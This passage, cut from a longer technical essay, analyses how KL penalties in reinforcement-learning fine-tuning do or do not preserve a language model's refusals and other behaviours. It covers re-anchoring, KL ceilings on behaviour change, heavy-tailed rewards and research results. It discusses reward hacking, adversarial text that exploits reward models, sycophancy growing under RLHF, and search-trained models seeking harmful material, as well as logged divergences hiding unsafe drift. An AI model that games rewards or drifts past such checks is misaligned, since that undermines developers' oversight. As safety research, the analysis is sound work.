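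| Second reward on this request | Odds of refusing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Same for refusing and complying | 16.5 to 1 | 94% |
| Favours complying, $r_2/\beta_2 = 2$ | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| Favours complying, $r_2/\beta_2 = 5$ | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Favours complying, $r_2/\beta_2 = 10$ | 1 to 1,336 | 0.07% |

If a second reward is the same for refusing and complying, the earlier safety training stays fully intact. A second reward that favours complying by exactly 5 cancels that training, and one that favours it by more than 5 makes the model less safe than it was before that training.

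Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters here. Canceling the earlier stage at $\beta = 0.1$ requires complying to earn 0.5 more reward than refusing. At $\beta = 0.001$, an advantage of 0.005 is enough, and a reward model could easily have an unintended bias of that size.

If the second developer starts from the safety-trained model but anchors the KL penalty to the original one, the term $r_1/\beta_1$ disappears from the formula. If the second reward is also the same for refusing and complying, the optimal refusal rate is 10%, as though the safety stage had never happened. The starting weights do not appear in the formula, so they can protect the safety training only if the second stage stops short of the optimum.

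Some training recipes repeat the same reward with a fresh anchor. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one example, ProRL, a method for long runs of reinforcement learning. With a fixed anchor, the accumulated penalty eventually dominates the objective and learning stalls, so ProRL periodically replaces the anchor with a recent snapshot of the model in training. If every round reached its optimum, ten rounds with the same reward would multiply each answer's probability by $e^{10r/\beta}$, as would a single round with a tenth of the penalty.

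The formula holds even if the earlier stage was SFT, distillation or a merge and used no reward, because a developer can define $r_1(y)/\beta_1$ as $\ln\big(\pi_1(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$ for any two checkpoints. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general version of this calculation, which Rafailov's team used to derive DPO. The calculation recovers the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, which does not affect the odds between answers. It requires both checkpoints, so it is impossible if the earlier one was never released.

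A developer who distrusts a single anchor could use several. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that, when the penalty is a weighted average of divergences from several anchors, their weighted geometric mean replaces $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With two possible answers, this means averaging the log-odds. If the reward ignores refusal, two equally weighted anchors that refuse 94% and 10% of the time would produce a model that refuses about 57% of the time. Averaging dilutes the effects of one anchor's unknown training, including good safety training as much as bad habits.

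### The change in any property

The developer usually cares about a whole class of answers, such as all refusals or all answers that contain dangerous instructions. Let $s(y)$ be any property of an answer. It could be 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, or it could be the answer's length. Write $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$ for the multiplier. With all averages taken over the anchor's answers, $Z$ is simply $\mathbb{E}[w]$, and the average of $s$ under the optimal model is $\mathbb{E}[s\,w]/\mathbb{E}[w]$. Subtracting the anchor's own average gives the change:

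$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[s] \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,w]-\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the property tend to have larger multipliers. A property therefore becomes more common if the anchor's high-reward answers tend to have it, even if the reward isn't based on that property. It becomes less common if those answers tend to lack it, and stays equally common if it is uncorrelated with the multiplier.

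Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved this result and applied it to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief. For a property that an answer either has or lacks, their formula becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where $p$ is the share of the anchor's answers that have the property, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average multipliers of answers with and without it. When the penalty is strong, it is enough to compare average rewards: sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

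With a weaker penalty, a behavior can become more common even if its average reward is lower than the alternative's. Suppose the anchor agrees with a false belief half the time, and every answer that corrects the user earns 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0.3, and the tenth is charming enough to earn 1, so agreeing answers average 0.37. At $\beta = 1$, agreement falls slightly, from 50% to 47%. With the same anchor and reward but $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 94%, because the multiplier for the charming answers is about 150 times the one for corrections.

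Shapira and colleagues add that an anchor that is already confident should change little, since $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. This holds only when the multipliers are moderate. The anchor in the refusal example refused 94% of the time, so $p(1-p)$ was 0.05, but a multiplier of 148 for complying still reduced refusals to 10%.

Everything in the formula concerns the anchor and the reward, so a developer can estimate the change before training. To do this, they sample answers from the anchor, score each one for reward and for the property, and compute the covariance. The estimate becomes unreliable when $\beta$ is small, because a few high-reward answers dominate the averages and the sample may miss them. Rewards of 0 or 1 avoid this problem if the anchor succeeds reasonably often.

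### When β is close to zero

Developers who train on verifiable rewards often use a very small $\beta$. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which applied the covariance result to safety, used 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the multiplier for a correct answer is $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits, so wrong answers almost vanish.

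The resulting model is the anchor conditioned on success, in which correct answers keep their original proportions and their probabilities are scaled up to sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model and shows that, of all models that never fail, it is the closest to the anchor. Its divergence from the anchor is $-\ln A$, where $A$ is the anchor's success rate, or 0.69 nats if the anchor succeeds half the time. At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is then less than a thousandth of the reward for one correct answer, so it barely discourages the model from always succeeding. It still favors the filtered model over the many other models that always succeed, since they all earn the same reward.

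Suppose a developer trains a coding model with a reward for passing tests. Half of the anchor's programs pass, and 30% of those contain a security hole, perhaps because skipping a check makes a program simpler to get right. Of the programs that fail, 10% contain one, so the anchor's overall rate is 20%. Training removes the failing programs and leaves the passing ones in their old proportions, so the rate of security holes rises to about 30%. The covariance formula gives the same result. The multiplier is effectively 1 for programs that pass and 0 for those that fail, so the covariance is $0.15 - 0.2\times0.5 = 0.05$, and dividing by the average multiplier of 0.5 gives an increase of 10 percentage points.

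The tests never measured security, and the penalty preserved every relative probability it was supposed to. The same training would have made the model safer if the failing programs had been the less secure ones. Safety stays constant at the optimum only if it is unrelated to success under the anchor. Cho and colleagues have to assume that it is unrelated for their strongest result.

The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the anchor. Dymetman calculates that reaching a success rate of 90% takes $\beta = 0.23$ when the anchor succeeds 10% of the time, and twice that when it succeeds half the time. A value copied from a project with a different anchor can therefore constrain the model much more or less than it did there.

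### Does history matter once the anchor is fixed?

The formula includes the anchor's output probabilities but not how the anchor acquired them. Suppose two anchors have identical output probabilities for every prompt, but one learned to refuse from a safety team's comparisons and the other by imitating a cautious teacher model. With the same reward and the same $\beta$, they have the same optimum. This seems to imply that a developer can test the anchor's behaviour and ignore its history.

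This is correct for the exact optimum, but nobody ever sees an anchor's full output distribution. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 independent answers to one prompt contain no example of some behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as 0.037% (about one answer in 2,700) at the 95% confidence level. If a later reward gives that behaviour 1 and everything else 0, then at $\beta = 0.1$ a rate of 0.037% grows to 89%. That calculation covers only one prompt. A developer can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that users will eventually write, and a hidden behaviour may appear only after an unusual one. A record of the anchor's training data and teachers would help the developer decide where to look.

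Real training also misses the optimum, and the preserved odds are among the first properties lost. Dymetman demonstrates this with a model small enough to compute exactly. It generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if the first and last tokens match. The model's choice of last token depends only on the middle token, so it cannot learn the rule in general, but it can satisfy it by repeating one token three times. At $\beta = 0.2$, the three sequences of this kind took up 97% of its output. At $\beta = 0.1$, a single sequence did. The other six valid sequences had almost disappeared, though they would have made up about 49% of the filtered model's output.

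The model was deliberately limited, and a large language model is far more flexible. But any such model can concentrate probability on a few successful answers more easily than it can rescale the probabilities of thousands evenly, and Dymetman saw a collapse at small $\beta$ even in a version of the model that could represent the target.

Experiments on full-sized models show a similar pattern, though less cleanly. In *ARMOR* (2026), raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the reverse KL, while the forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed far larger. *ARMOR* attributes the gap to the model dropping useful lines of reasoning that the anchor had. A large forward KL alone does not prove this, because the exact optimum also has a large forward KL. In the coding example, the optimal model is 0.69 nats from the anchor in the reverse direction and about 500 in the forward direction, only because it almost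 never writes failing programs.

The results in *The Invisible Leash?* are harder to reconcile with the formula. At the exact optimum, every correct answer becomes more likely, so no question should become harder to solve. Wu and colleagues gave models a thousand or more attempts at each benchmark question and counted the questions each model solved at least once. One ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had missed, but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance explains some of these changes, but it should not produce so many more losses than gains.

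The derivation is also limited because it treats each prompt separately, as if training could change the answers to one without affecting any other. The objective doesn't define a preferred answer for prompts outside the training set, which normally include benchmark questions. How the model's answers to those prompts change depends on the network's weights, which all prompts share.

Two anchor models with identical outputs can change differently under the same fine-tuning. The weights that produce refusals may play little part in mathematics in one model, while a different training history may have left the other relying on many of the same weights for both abilities. Reinforcement learning on mathematics would then leave refusals mostly unchanged in the first model but could change them a great deal in the second.

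## How much can change while the penalty stays small?

Developers usually log the divergence from the anchor during training. Whether a low value rules out a change in a behaviour depends on how common that behaviour was in the anchor and on what the value averages over.

### A ceiling for any one behaviour

Take one prompt and one behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions. The anchor shows the behaviour with probability $p$ and the new model with probability $q$. Sorting all possible answers into two groups, those that show the behaviour and those that don't, can only lower the divergence between the two models (the data-processing inequality). So

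$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{anchor})$$

Given $p$ and the divergence, we can solve this for the highest or lowest possible $q$. The table gives the results for a behaviour the anchor shows 0.1% of the time, and for an anchor that refuses a harmful request 94% of the time.

| Divergence on this prompt | Behaviour at 0.1% can rise to | Refusals at 94% can fall to |
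|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.8% | 90% |
| 0.1 nats | 4% | 81% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 41% |
| 5 nats | 80% | 0% |

The limits in the table are exact. A model reaches the limit by scaling up the probability of every answer that shows the behaviour by one factor and scaling down all the others by another. Any other change, such as a change in tone, uses some of the divergence and leaves less for the behaviour. A behaviour gets near its limit only if training pushes it there.

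A behaviour's rarity in the original model is weak protection against fine-tuning making it common, because the KL divergence required grows only logarithmically as the behaviour gets rarer. If the original model shows a behaviour with probability $p$, making it universal requires a KL divergence of at most $\ln(1/p)$ nats. That is 6.9 nats for a behaviour that appears in one answer in a thousand, and 13.8 for one in a million.

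Cho and colleagues prove a different limit for training with verifiable rewards. A model's safety rate on a prompt can change by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each answer's probability. Once the divergence reaches 1, the limit allows a change of 100 percentage points and so rules nothing out. The divergence is exactly 1 in the earlier coding example, where training removed the half of programs that failed their tests, yet the rate of security holes rose by only 10 percentage points.

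### Divergences in published runs

Some papers report the divergence of a whole answer and others the average per token, and this choice can matter more than the reported value. For example, *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, divides the divergence by the length of the answer.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) trained a language model that runs the same layers several times. In a successful run on school mathematics, the KL divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084. In a run on harder problems, it reached only 0.003 and the model barely changed. If 0.084 is the total for a whole answer, a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of answers could rise to about 3%. If it is an average per token, the total for a 200-token answer is about 17 nats, which is enough for the same behaviour to appear in every answer.

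A total KL divergence of several nats is ordinary. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model generates $n$ answers and a reward model picks the best, with no change to the weights. The divergence from the original model is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence for a similar amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Some changes increase it without affecting the reward at all, while a small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially and add little divergence.

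A per-token average also doesn't show where in the answer the change happened. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, one token position at a time, and found that the divergence was largest at the opening of the answer and fell sharply afterwards. The total divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token (*Sparse but Critical*, 2026), so 5 nats of divergence at the opening of a 500-token answer appear in a log as 0.01 nats per token. A model often commits to refusing or complying in its opening words too, so the probability of either could rise from 0.1% to 80% with the same logged average.

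### What the average over prompts leaves out

The penalty in the training objective is also an average over prompts. If the average is 0.05 nats over 100 prompts, 99 of them may show no change while the divergence on the remaining one is 5 nats. At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty subtracts only 0.005 from the reward on that prompt, and Cho's team used a $\beta$ ten times smaller for its 7-billion-parameter models. A developer who logs the highest divergence on any prompt, as well as the average, would at least notice the change.

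The penalty is averaged only over training prompts, but training can also change the answers to other prompts through the shared weights. Cho's team trained models on mathematics only and then gave them 1,000 harmful prompts. The harmfulness rate fell from 63% to 38% for one mathematics model and rose from 10% to 16% for a 32-billion-parameter chat model. The penalty did not measure either change directly. Unless the developer also computes it on safety prompts, it can restrain such changes only by limiting how far the weights move.

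### Many small steps

Re-anchoring can turn a series of small changes into a large one. Suppose ten developers train a model in turn, each using the model they received as the anchor. On some prompt, each developer's reward is slightly higher for a behaviour that the first model shows 0.1% of the time. If the difference in reward equals $\beta$, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $e$, about 2.7, at each stage.

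| After stage | Share of answers | Divergence from the stage's own anchor | Divergence from the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 nats | 0.001 nats |
| 3 | 2% | 0.007 nats | 0.04 nats |
| 5 | 13% | 0.04 nats | 0.5 nats |
| 7 | 52% | 0.12 nats | 2.9 nats |
| 10 | 96% | 0.03 nats | 6.4 nats |

No developer sees a divergence of more than about 0.12 nats, and the divergences of all ten stages add up to only 0.48 nats, but the final model's true divergence from the first is 6.4 nats. This gap is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which would prevent the overall divergence from exceeding the sum of the stages. So even a model card that listed the divergence of every stage would badly understate how far the final model is from the first.

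The example assumes that every stage shifts the odds of the behaviour in the same direction. If each stage were equally likely to raise or lower them, the changes would partly cancel, and a typical increase over ten stages would bring the behaviour's probability to about 2%. But developers often train on similar preference data or use the same judge models, so successive stages would tend to repeat the same bias.

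This is why it matters that the number of earlier training stages is unknown. The same small push adds 0.2 percentage points to a behaviour that occurs 0.1% of the time and 24 points to one that occurs 29% of the time. A developer who tests the right prompt will see how common the behaviour already is. For untested prompts, the only clue is how many stages came before and what they rewarded, and the developer can't infer either from the divergence from the downloaded model.

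Re-anchoring also happens within a single training run, as in ProRL and *Scaling Up RL* (2025). *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards shorter reasoning, refreshes the anchor at fixed intervals to prevent any single large drift. This guards against a sudden collapse but does not limit the total drift from many small changes.

Resets can still improve performance on the task being trained. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. A stronger reward model labelled the preference data for the reward model used in training and also scored the summaries. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 62% with a fixed anchor. Lowering $\beta$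 could not match this, although in theory it leads to the same optimum as resetting. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to resets steering training towards solutions where the reward model is more accurate. The scores measure only the summaries, not whether the model kept the anchor's other behaviours.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives more cautious advice. It describes runs in which the reward rises steadily and the divergence climbs while scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. If the anchor is meant to protect the original model's abilities, the guide suggests leaving it fixed and raising $\beta$ or stopping earlier.

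### When the reward has a heavy tail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some kinds of flawed reward, the penalty cannot limit the damage, however strong it is. They write the reward as an answer's true quality plus an error, and ask how often the anchor's answers receive extreme scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a score $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

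Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so one answer in a million scores above 100. A new model that gives such answers one time in a hundred gains at least 1 in average reward, with a divergence of about 0.08 nats. A model that scores above a million one time in 10,000 gains about 100 or more, with a divergence of 0.003 nats. With even higher scores at lower frequencies, a model can reach any average reward while the divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. The closed-form optimum does not exist for such a reward because its normalizing constant $Z$ is infinite.

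If the extreme scores come from errors, the true quality of the answers need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A high reward and a small divergence therefore don't show that the model is better. The result is less alarming for what the penalty preserves, because a model that exploits the reward one time in 10,000 behaves like its anchor the rest of the time, and the ceiling on each behaviour still holds.

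The proof shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler's team did in some experiments. In such runs, the model can use more extreme exploits by giving up quality elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues expect that quality would end up near where it started, though they haven't proved this.

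This argument assumes that the reward has a heavy tail, which needs checking in each case. A reward that is always 0 or 1 cannot have one, and a developer can remove the tail from other rewards by clipping them. Starling 7B, one of two open reward models that Kwa's team tested, gave scores close to a normal distribution on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, although its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for adversarial token sequences found one that scored 2.24, compared with a usual score of 0.33. Using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward.

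In theory, if the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimal model better without limit. Gao's team instead saw quality rise and then fall as training went on. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails in practice, because answers with large errors tend to be bad in other ways. A light-tailed reward therefore rules out the failure described by the heavy-tailed theorem, but not reward hacking in general.

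Heavy tails can also appear when a reward model is attacked. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find token sequences that a reward model scores abnormally high, even when the text is nonsense. The reward model received only the answer's tokens, not the prompt. Under a KL penalty, its scores kept rising with divergence, while those of a second reward model rose and then fell. The team designed this setup to be exploited, and they agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Still, the result suggests that a test on the anchor's typical answers, like the one Kwa's team ran, can miss a tail that optimization later reaches.

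### When the anchor is a predictor

The other criticism, from *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), concerns an anchor trained to predict what trusted people would do. The developer wants the new model to stay close to those people but can only penalize its distance from the predictor. A good predictor must leave some probability for actions the people would never take, because its data cannot rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely.

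The proof uses an idealized predictor that weights every possible computer program as an explanation of the data, with more weight on shorter programs. For any program that imitates the people, a slightly longer one does the same until some unprecedented event and then pursues the reward by any means. The two programs fit the data equally well until the event happens. If the second program is longer by $\Delta$ bits, the predictor gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the first one's weight, so after the event the new model can switch to pursuing the reward with a KL penalty of roughly $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats.

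This penalty doesn't depend on how long the model then runs, and it depends only indirectly on the amount of training data. With more data, the next unprecedented event takes a longer program to describe, but the program's length grows extremely slowly.

Cohen's team looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open-weight language model, using the pretrained version as the anchor. The model being trained played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Its total divergence from the anchor could not exceed a fixed limit over the 256-token conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which the anchor also predicted more silence.

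With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, still preferred the untrained model's conversations 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 ($e^{10}$) real conversations with a teacher goes like this, so the new model probably diverged more from real people than from the predictor. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent at least as often, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

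It is unclear how much of this carries over to a downloaded chat model. No real network is the idealized predictor, and nobody knows $\Delta$ for a real network. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, the switch would require 69 nats, far more than either budget in the experiment. The experiment also supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour that earned a good reward, but the argument needs the best strategies for a reward to be simple in general, which the experiment did not show. And post-training changes an anchor from a predictor of human text into a model that also reflects rewards and refusals.

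These objections do not resolve the concern about unfamiliar situations. An anchor's probabilities are least reliable for prompts where it had little training, and a developer without a record of the training data cannot tell which prompts those are.

### Stronger divergences and older anchors

One option is to penalize large increases in probability more heavily. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposed adding a chi-squared penalty to preference training, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses a broad family of alternatives. Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. It approaches the KL divergence at order 1 and equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ at order 2, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. Higher orders put more weight on the answers whose probability grew most.

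If a behaviour starts at 0.1%, a limit of 0.1 nats on the order-2 Rényi divergence lets it rise to 1.1%, compared with 4% under the same limit on KL. A limit of 5 nats allows 38%, compared with 80%. Zhang's team also proved that the gain in reward stays bounded under the Rényi penalty for a large class of heavy-tailed rewards. Their experiments included rewards raised to the sixth power or higher to create heavy tails. The second reward model's score levelled off under the Rényi penalty instead of collapsing.

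A stronger divergence can, however, eliminate answers that a KL penalty would only make rarer. At order 2, the optimal model multiplies each answer's probability by the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold, and answers below the threshold get zero probability. A stronger divergence also has the KL penalty's other gaps. If a developer averages it over the training prompts, it still doesn't measure changes on any other prompt.

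Cohen and colleagues propose changing the anchor instead. Their anchor would give each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the trusted people assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If one of the models is right, staying close to this anchor guarantees staying at least as close to the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an anchor for a language model.

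Keeping the original model as the anchor is simpler, and it prevents small steps from accumulating. If all ten developers in the example had anchored to the first model, each new reward would have replaced the previous one in the optimum instead of adding to it, and the behaviour would have ended at 0.3% rather than 96%. But good changes don't accumulate either, so the penalty would no longer protect safety training from an intermediate stage. A developer can instead train against the latest model and separately measure the divergence from the original, which would have shown the 6.4 nats. Both options require the original checkpoint, and the last developer in a chain may not know which model that was or may be unable to download it.

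## Does the penalty keep an anchor's safety behaviour in experiments?

Models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code usually answer harmful prompts much as their anchors did. Few experiments have trained the same model with and without the KL penalty, so it is hard to tell whether the penalty is the reason.

### Training on mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with their starting checkpoints. Six were trained with RLVR on mathematics or coding. Cho's team trained three of these and downloaded the other three. The last two models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, were trained with SFT on large sets of worked solutions.

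Every model answered the same 1,418 prompts from five sets. BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful requests, made up 1,000 of them. The other sets covered hate speech (178 prompts), physical safety (100), harmful questions (100) and polarizing topics such as immigration (40). A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful, and another model scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4. On average, RLVR lowered the harmfulness rate by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 4. SFT raised it by 25 points.

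Cho's team had used the covariance formula to predict that RLVR would not change safety. They assumed that each answer follows one of a limited number of paths, which determines its chances of being correct and of being safe, and that correctness and safety are statistically independent under the anchor. Independence holds automatically for harmful requests, because they have no correct answer for a checker to reward and so every answer earns the same reward. But the models trained only on mathematics or code, so the experiment tested whether training on one kind of prompt affects safety on another, which the theorem doesn't cover.

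The average change also hides a difference between anchors. In the table, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. REINFORCE++ is a related algorithm.

| Anchor | RLVR training | BeaverTails harmfulness rate, before | After | Change over all 1,418 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 63% | 38% | −20 points |
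| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 63% | 53% | −9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26% | 28% | +3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14% | 17% | +2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Coding, GRPO | 14% | 15% | +1 point |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 10% | 16% | +4 points |

The last column averages to the published −3 points, but the whole decrease comes from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other four became more harmful, by 2.4 points on average. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rise on BeaverTails is about four times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

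Most of the models ended up near their anchors, whether the anchor was safe or not. Even after the largest improvement in the table, the model trained with REINFORCE++ was more harmful on BeaverTails than any of the RLVR models with a different anchor. Some of that improvement may not be real. The model's average score from the other judge fell only from 2.90 to 2.76 out of 4, and the classifier used to calculate the harmfulness rate does not count vague or very short answers as harmful.

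The comparison with SFT is less informative than the 25 points make it seem, because the SFT models had also changed far more in mathematics than the RLVR model. Both SFT models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and their harmfulness rates on BeaverTails rose from 10% to 28% and 50%. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the anchor solved 13% of the problems, the RLVR model 17%, and the SFT models 60% and 53%. The RLVR model had stayed close to its anchor in nearly everything the team measured. A fairer test would compare the two methods after equal gains in mathematics.

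The study also cannot isolate the effect of the KL penalty. In their own runs, Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 or 0.001, depending on the model's size. They didn't vary β for a given model or train one with β set to zero, so the models might have stayed just as close to the anchor without the penalty.

Refusal tests can also miss a change in behaviour. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama chat models with a KL penalty to answer questions using a search engine. The trained models refused plain harmful requests about as often as before. But when prompted to begin with a search, they looked for harmful material much more readily than the original models did. One model, asked about money laundering, searched separately for several steps in the process.

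Training plausibly reinforced searches that closely repeat the question, because on ordinary trivia questions such searches tend to find the answer and so earn the reward. The original models more often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, for example on the legal consequences of money laundering. An evaluation that counted only refusals would have shown almost no problem.

### Staying close without a penalty

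Models trained with reinforcement learning tend to stay near their starting model even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward for correct answers and no KL term. They then tested older skills such as common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding. Among models with similar scores on the new task, those trained with GRPO had kept nearly all of their older skills, while those trained with SFT had lost a good deal.

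Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it already gives with some probability, and each update makes some of them more likely. SFT trains it towards the answers in the dataset, however unlikely it was to write them.

One experiment compared four methods on the science questions to test whether learning from wrong answers protects older skills. GRPO trains on the model's own answers and makes the wrong ones less likely. A simpler method trained only on the model's own correct answers and kept older skills about as well as GRPO, so learning from wrong answers wasn't what protected them. Standard SFT and a method that added wrong answers from another model both led to more forgetting.

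The KL divergence on the new task also predicted how much a model forgot. In the language models, a curve based on the forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition experiment, where the team could train models to completion many times, it explained 96%. Changes in the weights or in the network's internal activations were much weaker predictors of forgetting.

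The image experiment also examined the effect of distance moved separately from that of the training method. A small network learned to label handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the team could calculate which set of fully correct labels was closest to the network's existing predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that a developer using SFT could preserve more of the anchor by choosing example answers to which the anchor already assigns high probability.

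For rewards of 0 or 1, the team proved that under certain conditions, reinforcement learning without a penalty converges to the model closest to the starting point among those that always succeed. This is the filtered model from the theory above, provided the network can represent it. Otherwise, as with Dymetman's small model, the closest model that always succeeds may still be far from the starting point.

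Shenfeld's experiments make it plausible, but do not show, that the models in Cho's study would have kept their refusals without a penalty. Refusing harmful requests was not among the older skills tested, and safety training may be easier to disturb than general knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that they had not tested the largest models and do not know why a larger divergence on one task damages skills on another.

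*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models of several sizes for safety, then tracked their safety while fine-tuning them on school mathematics with no KL penalty or other regularizer. It concluded that all the models stayed within about the same KL divergence of their starting points until they began to overfit. Even one nat of divergence on a harmful prompt leaves room for a large drop in the probability of refusal, so a limit on divergence does not by itself protect refusals.

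### What current recipes do

DeepSeek's 2024 GRPO method included a KL penalty towards a fixed anchor. The reverse KL is still the default in popular training software such as verl, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of the penalty weight β with verifiable rewards, and uses a β of 1 only as a stress test.

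Other recipes weaken the penalty or drop it. Cho's coefficients were 40 to 400 times smaller than 0.04, and ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically resets the anchor. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites Yu and colleagues (2025), who leave out the penalty so that the model can change more. It also cites other work that reports better reasoning and stability with a carefully designed KL term. Among commercial developers, Cursor used a KL term for Composer 2, while Harvey mentions none for Tenet.

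In theory, lowering β from 0.04 to 0.0001 makes little difference when rewards are 0 or 1, because both values give nearly the filtered model. But if the penalty is removed altogether, only the way training proceeds favours the filtered model over one that gives the same memorized solution every time.

Developers mostly choose between these options by task scores, but a mathematics score that holds up without a penalty is not evidence that refusals do too. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that removing the penalty made relatively little difference to the performance of a small Qwen3 model. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) studies models trained without checking whether their answers were correct. The size of the penalty had little effect on mathematics, the subject of the training, but needed careful tuning for the models to do well in other subjects. *Enhancing Reinforcement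 Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that dropping the penalty is often unwise, because an unconstrained model can drift into incoherent text.

Even two recipes with the same β can apply different penalties. Let $\rho$ be the anchor's probability for a token divided by the new model's probability for it. Averaged over tokens the new model writes, both $-\ln\rho$ and $\rho - \ln\rho - 1$ equal the reverse KL. InstructGPT used the simpler estimate, while DeepSeek used the longer one, which is never negative and which GRPO adds directly to the loss. Training then differentiates the estimate but ignores the fact that changing the model also changes which tokens it writes. When the model has just written the tokens itself, the average gradient of the longer estimate is

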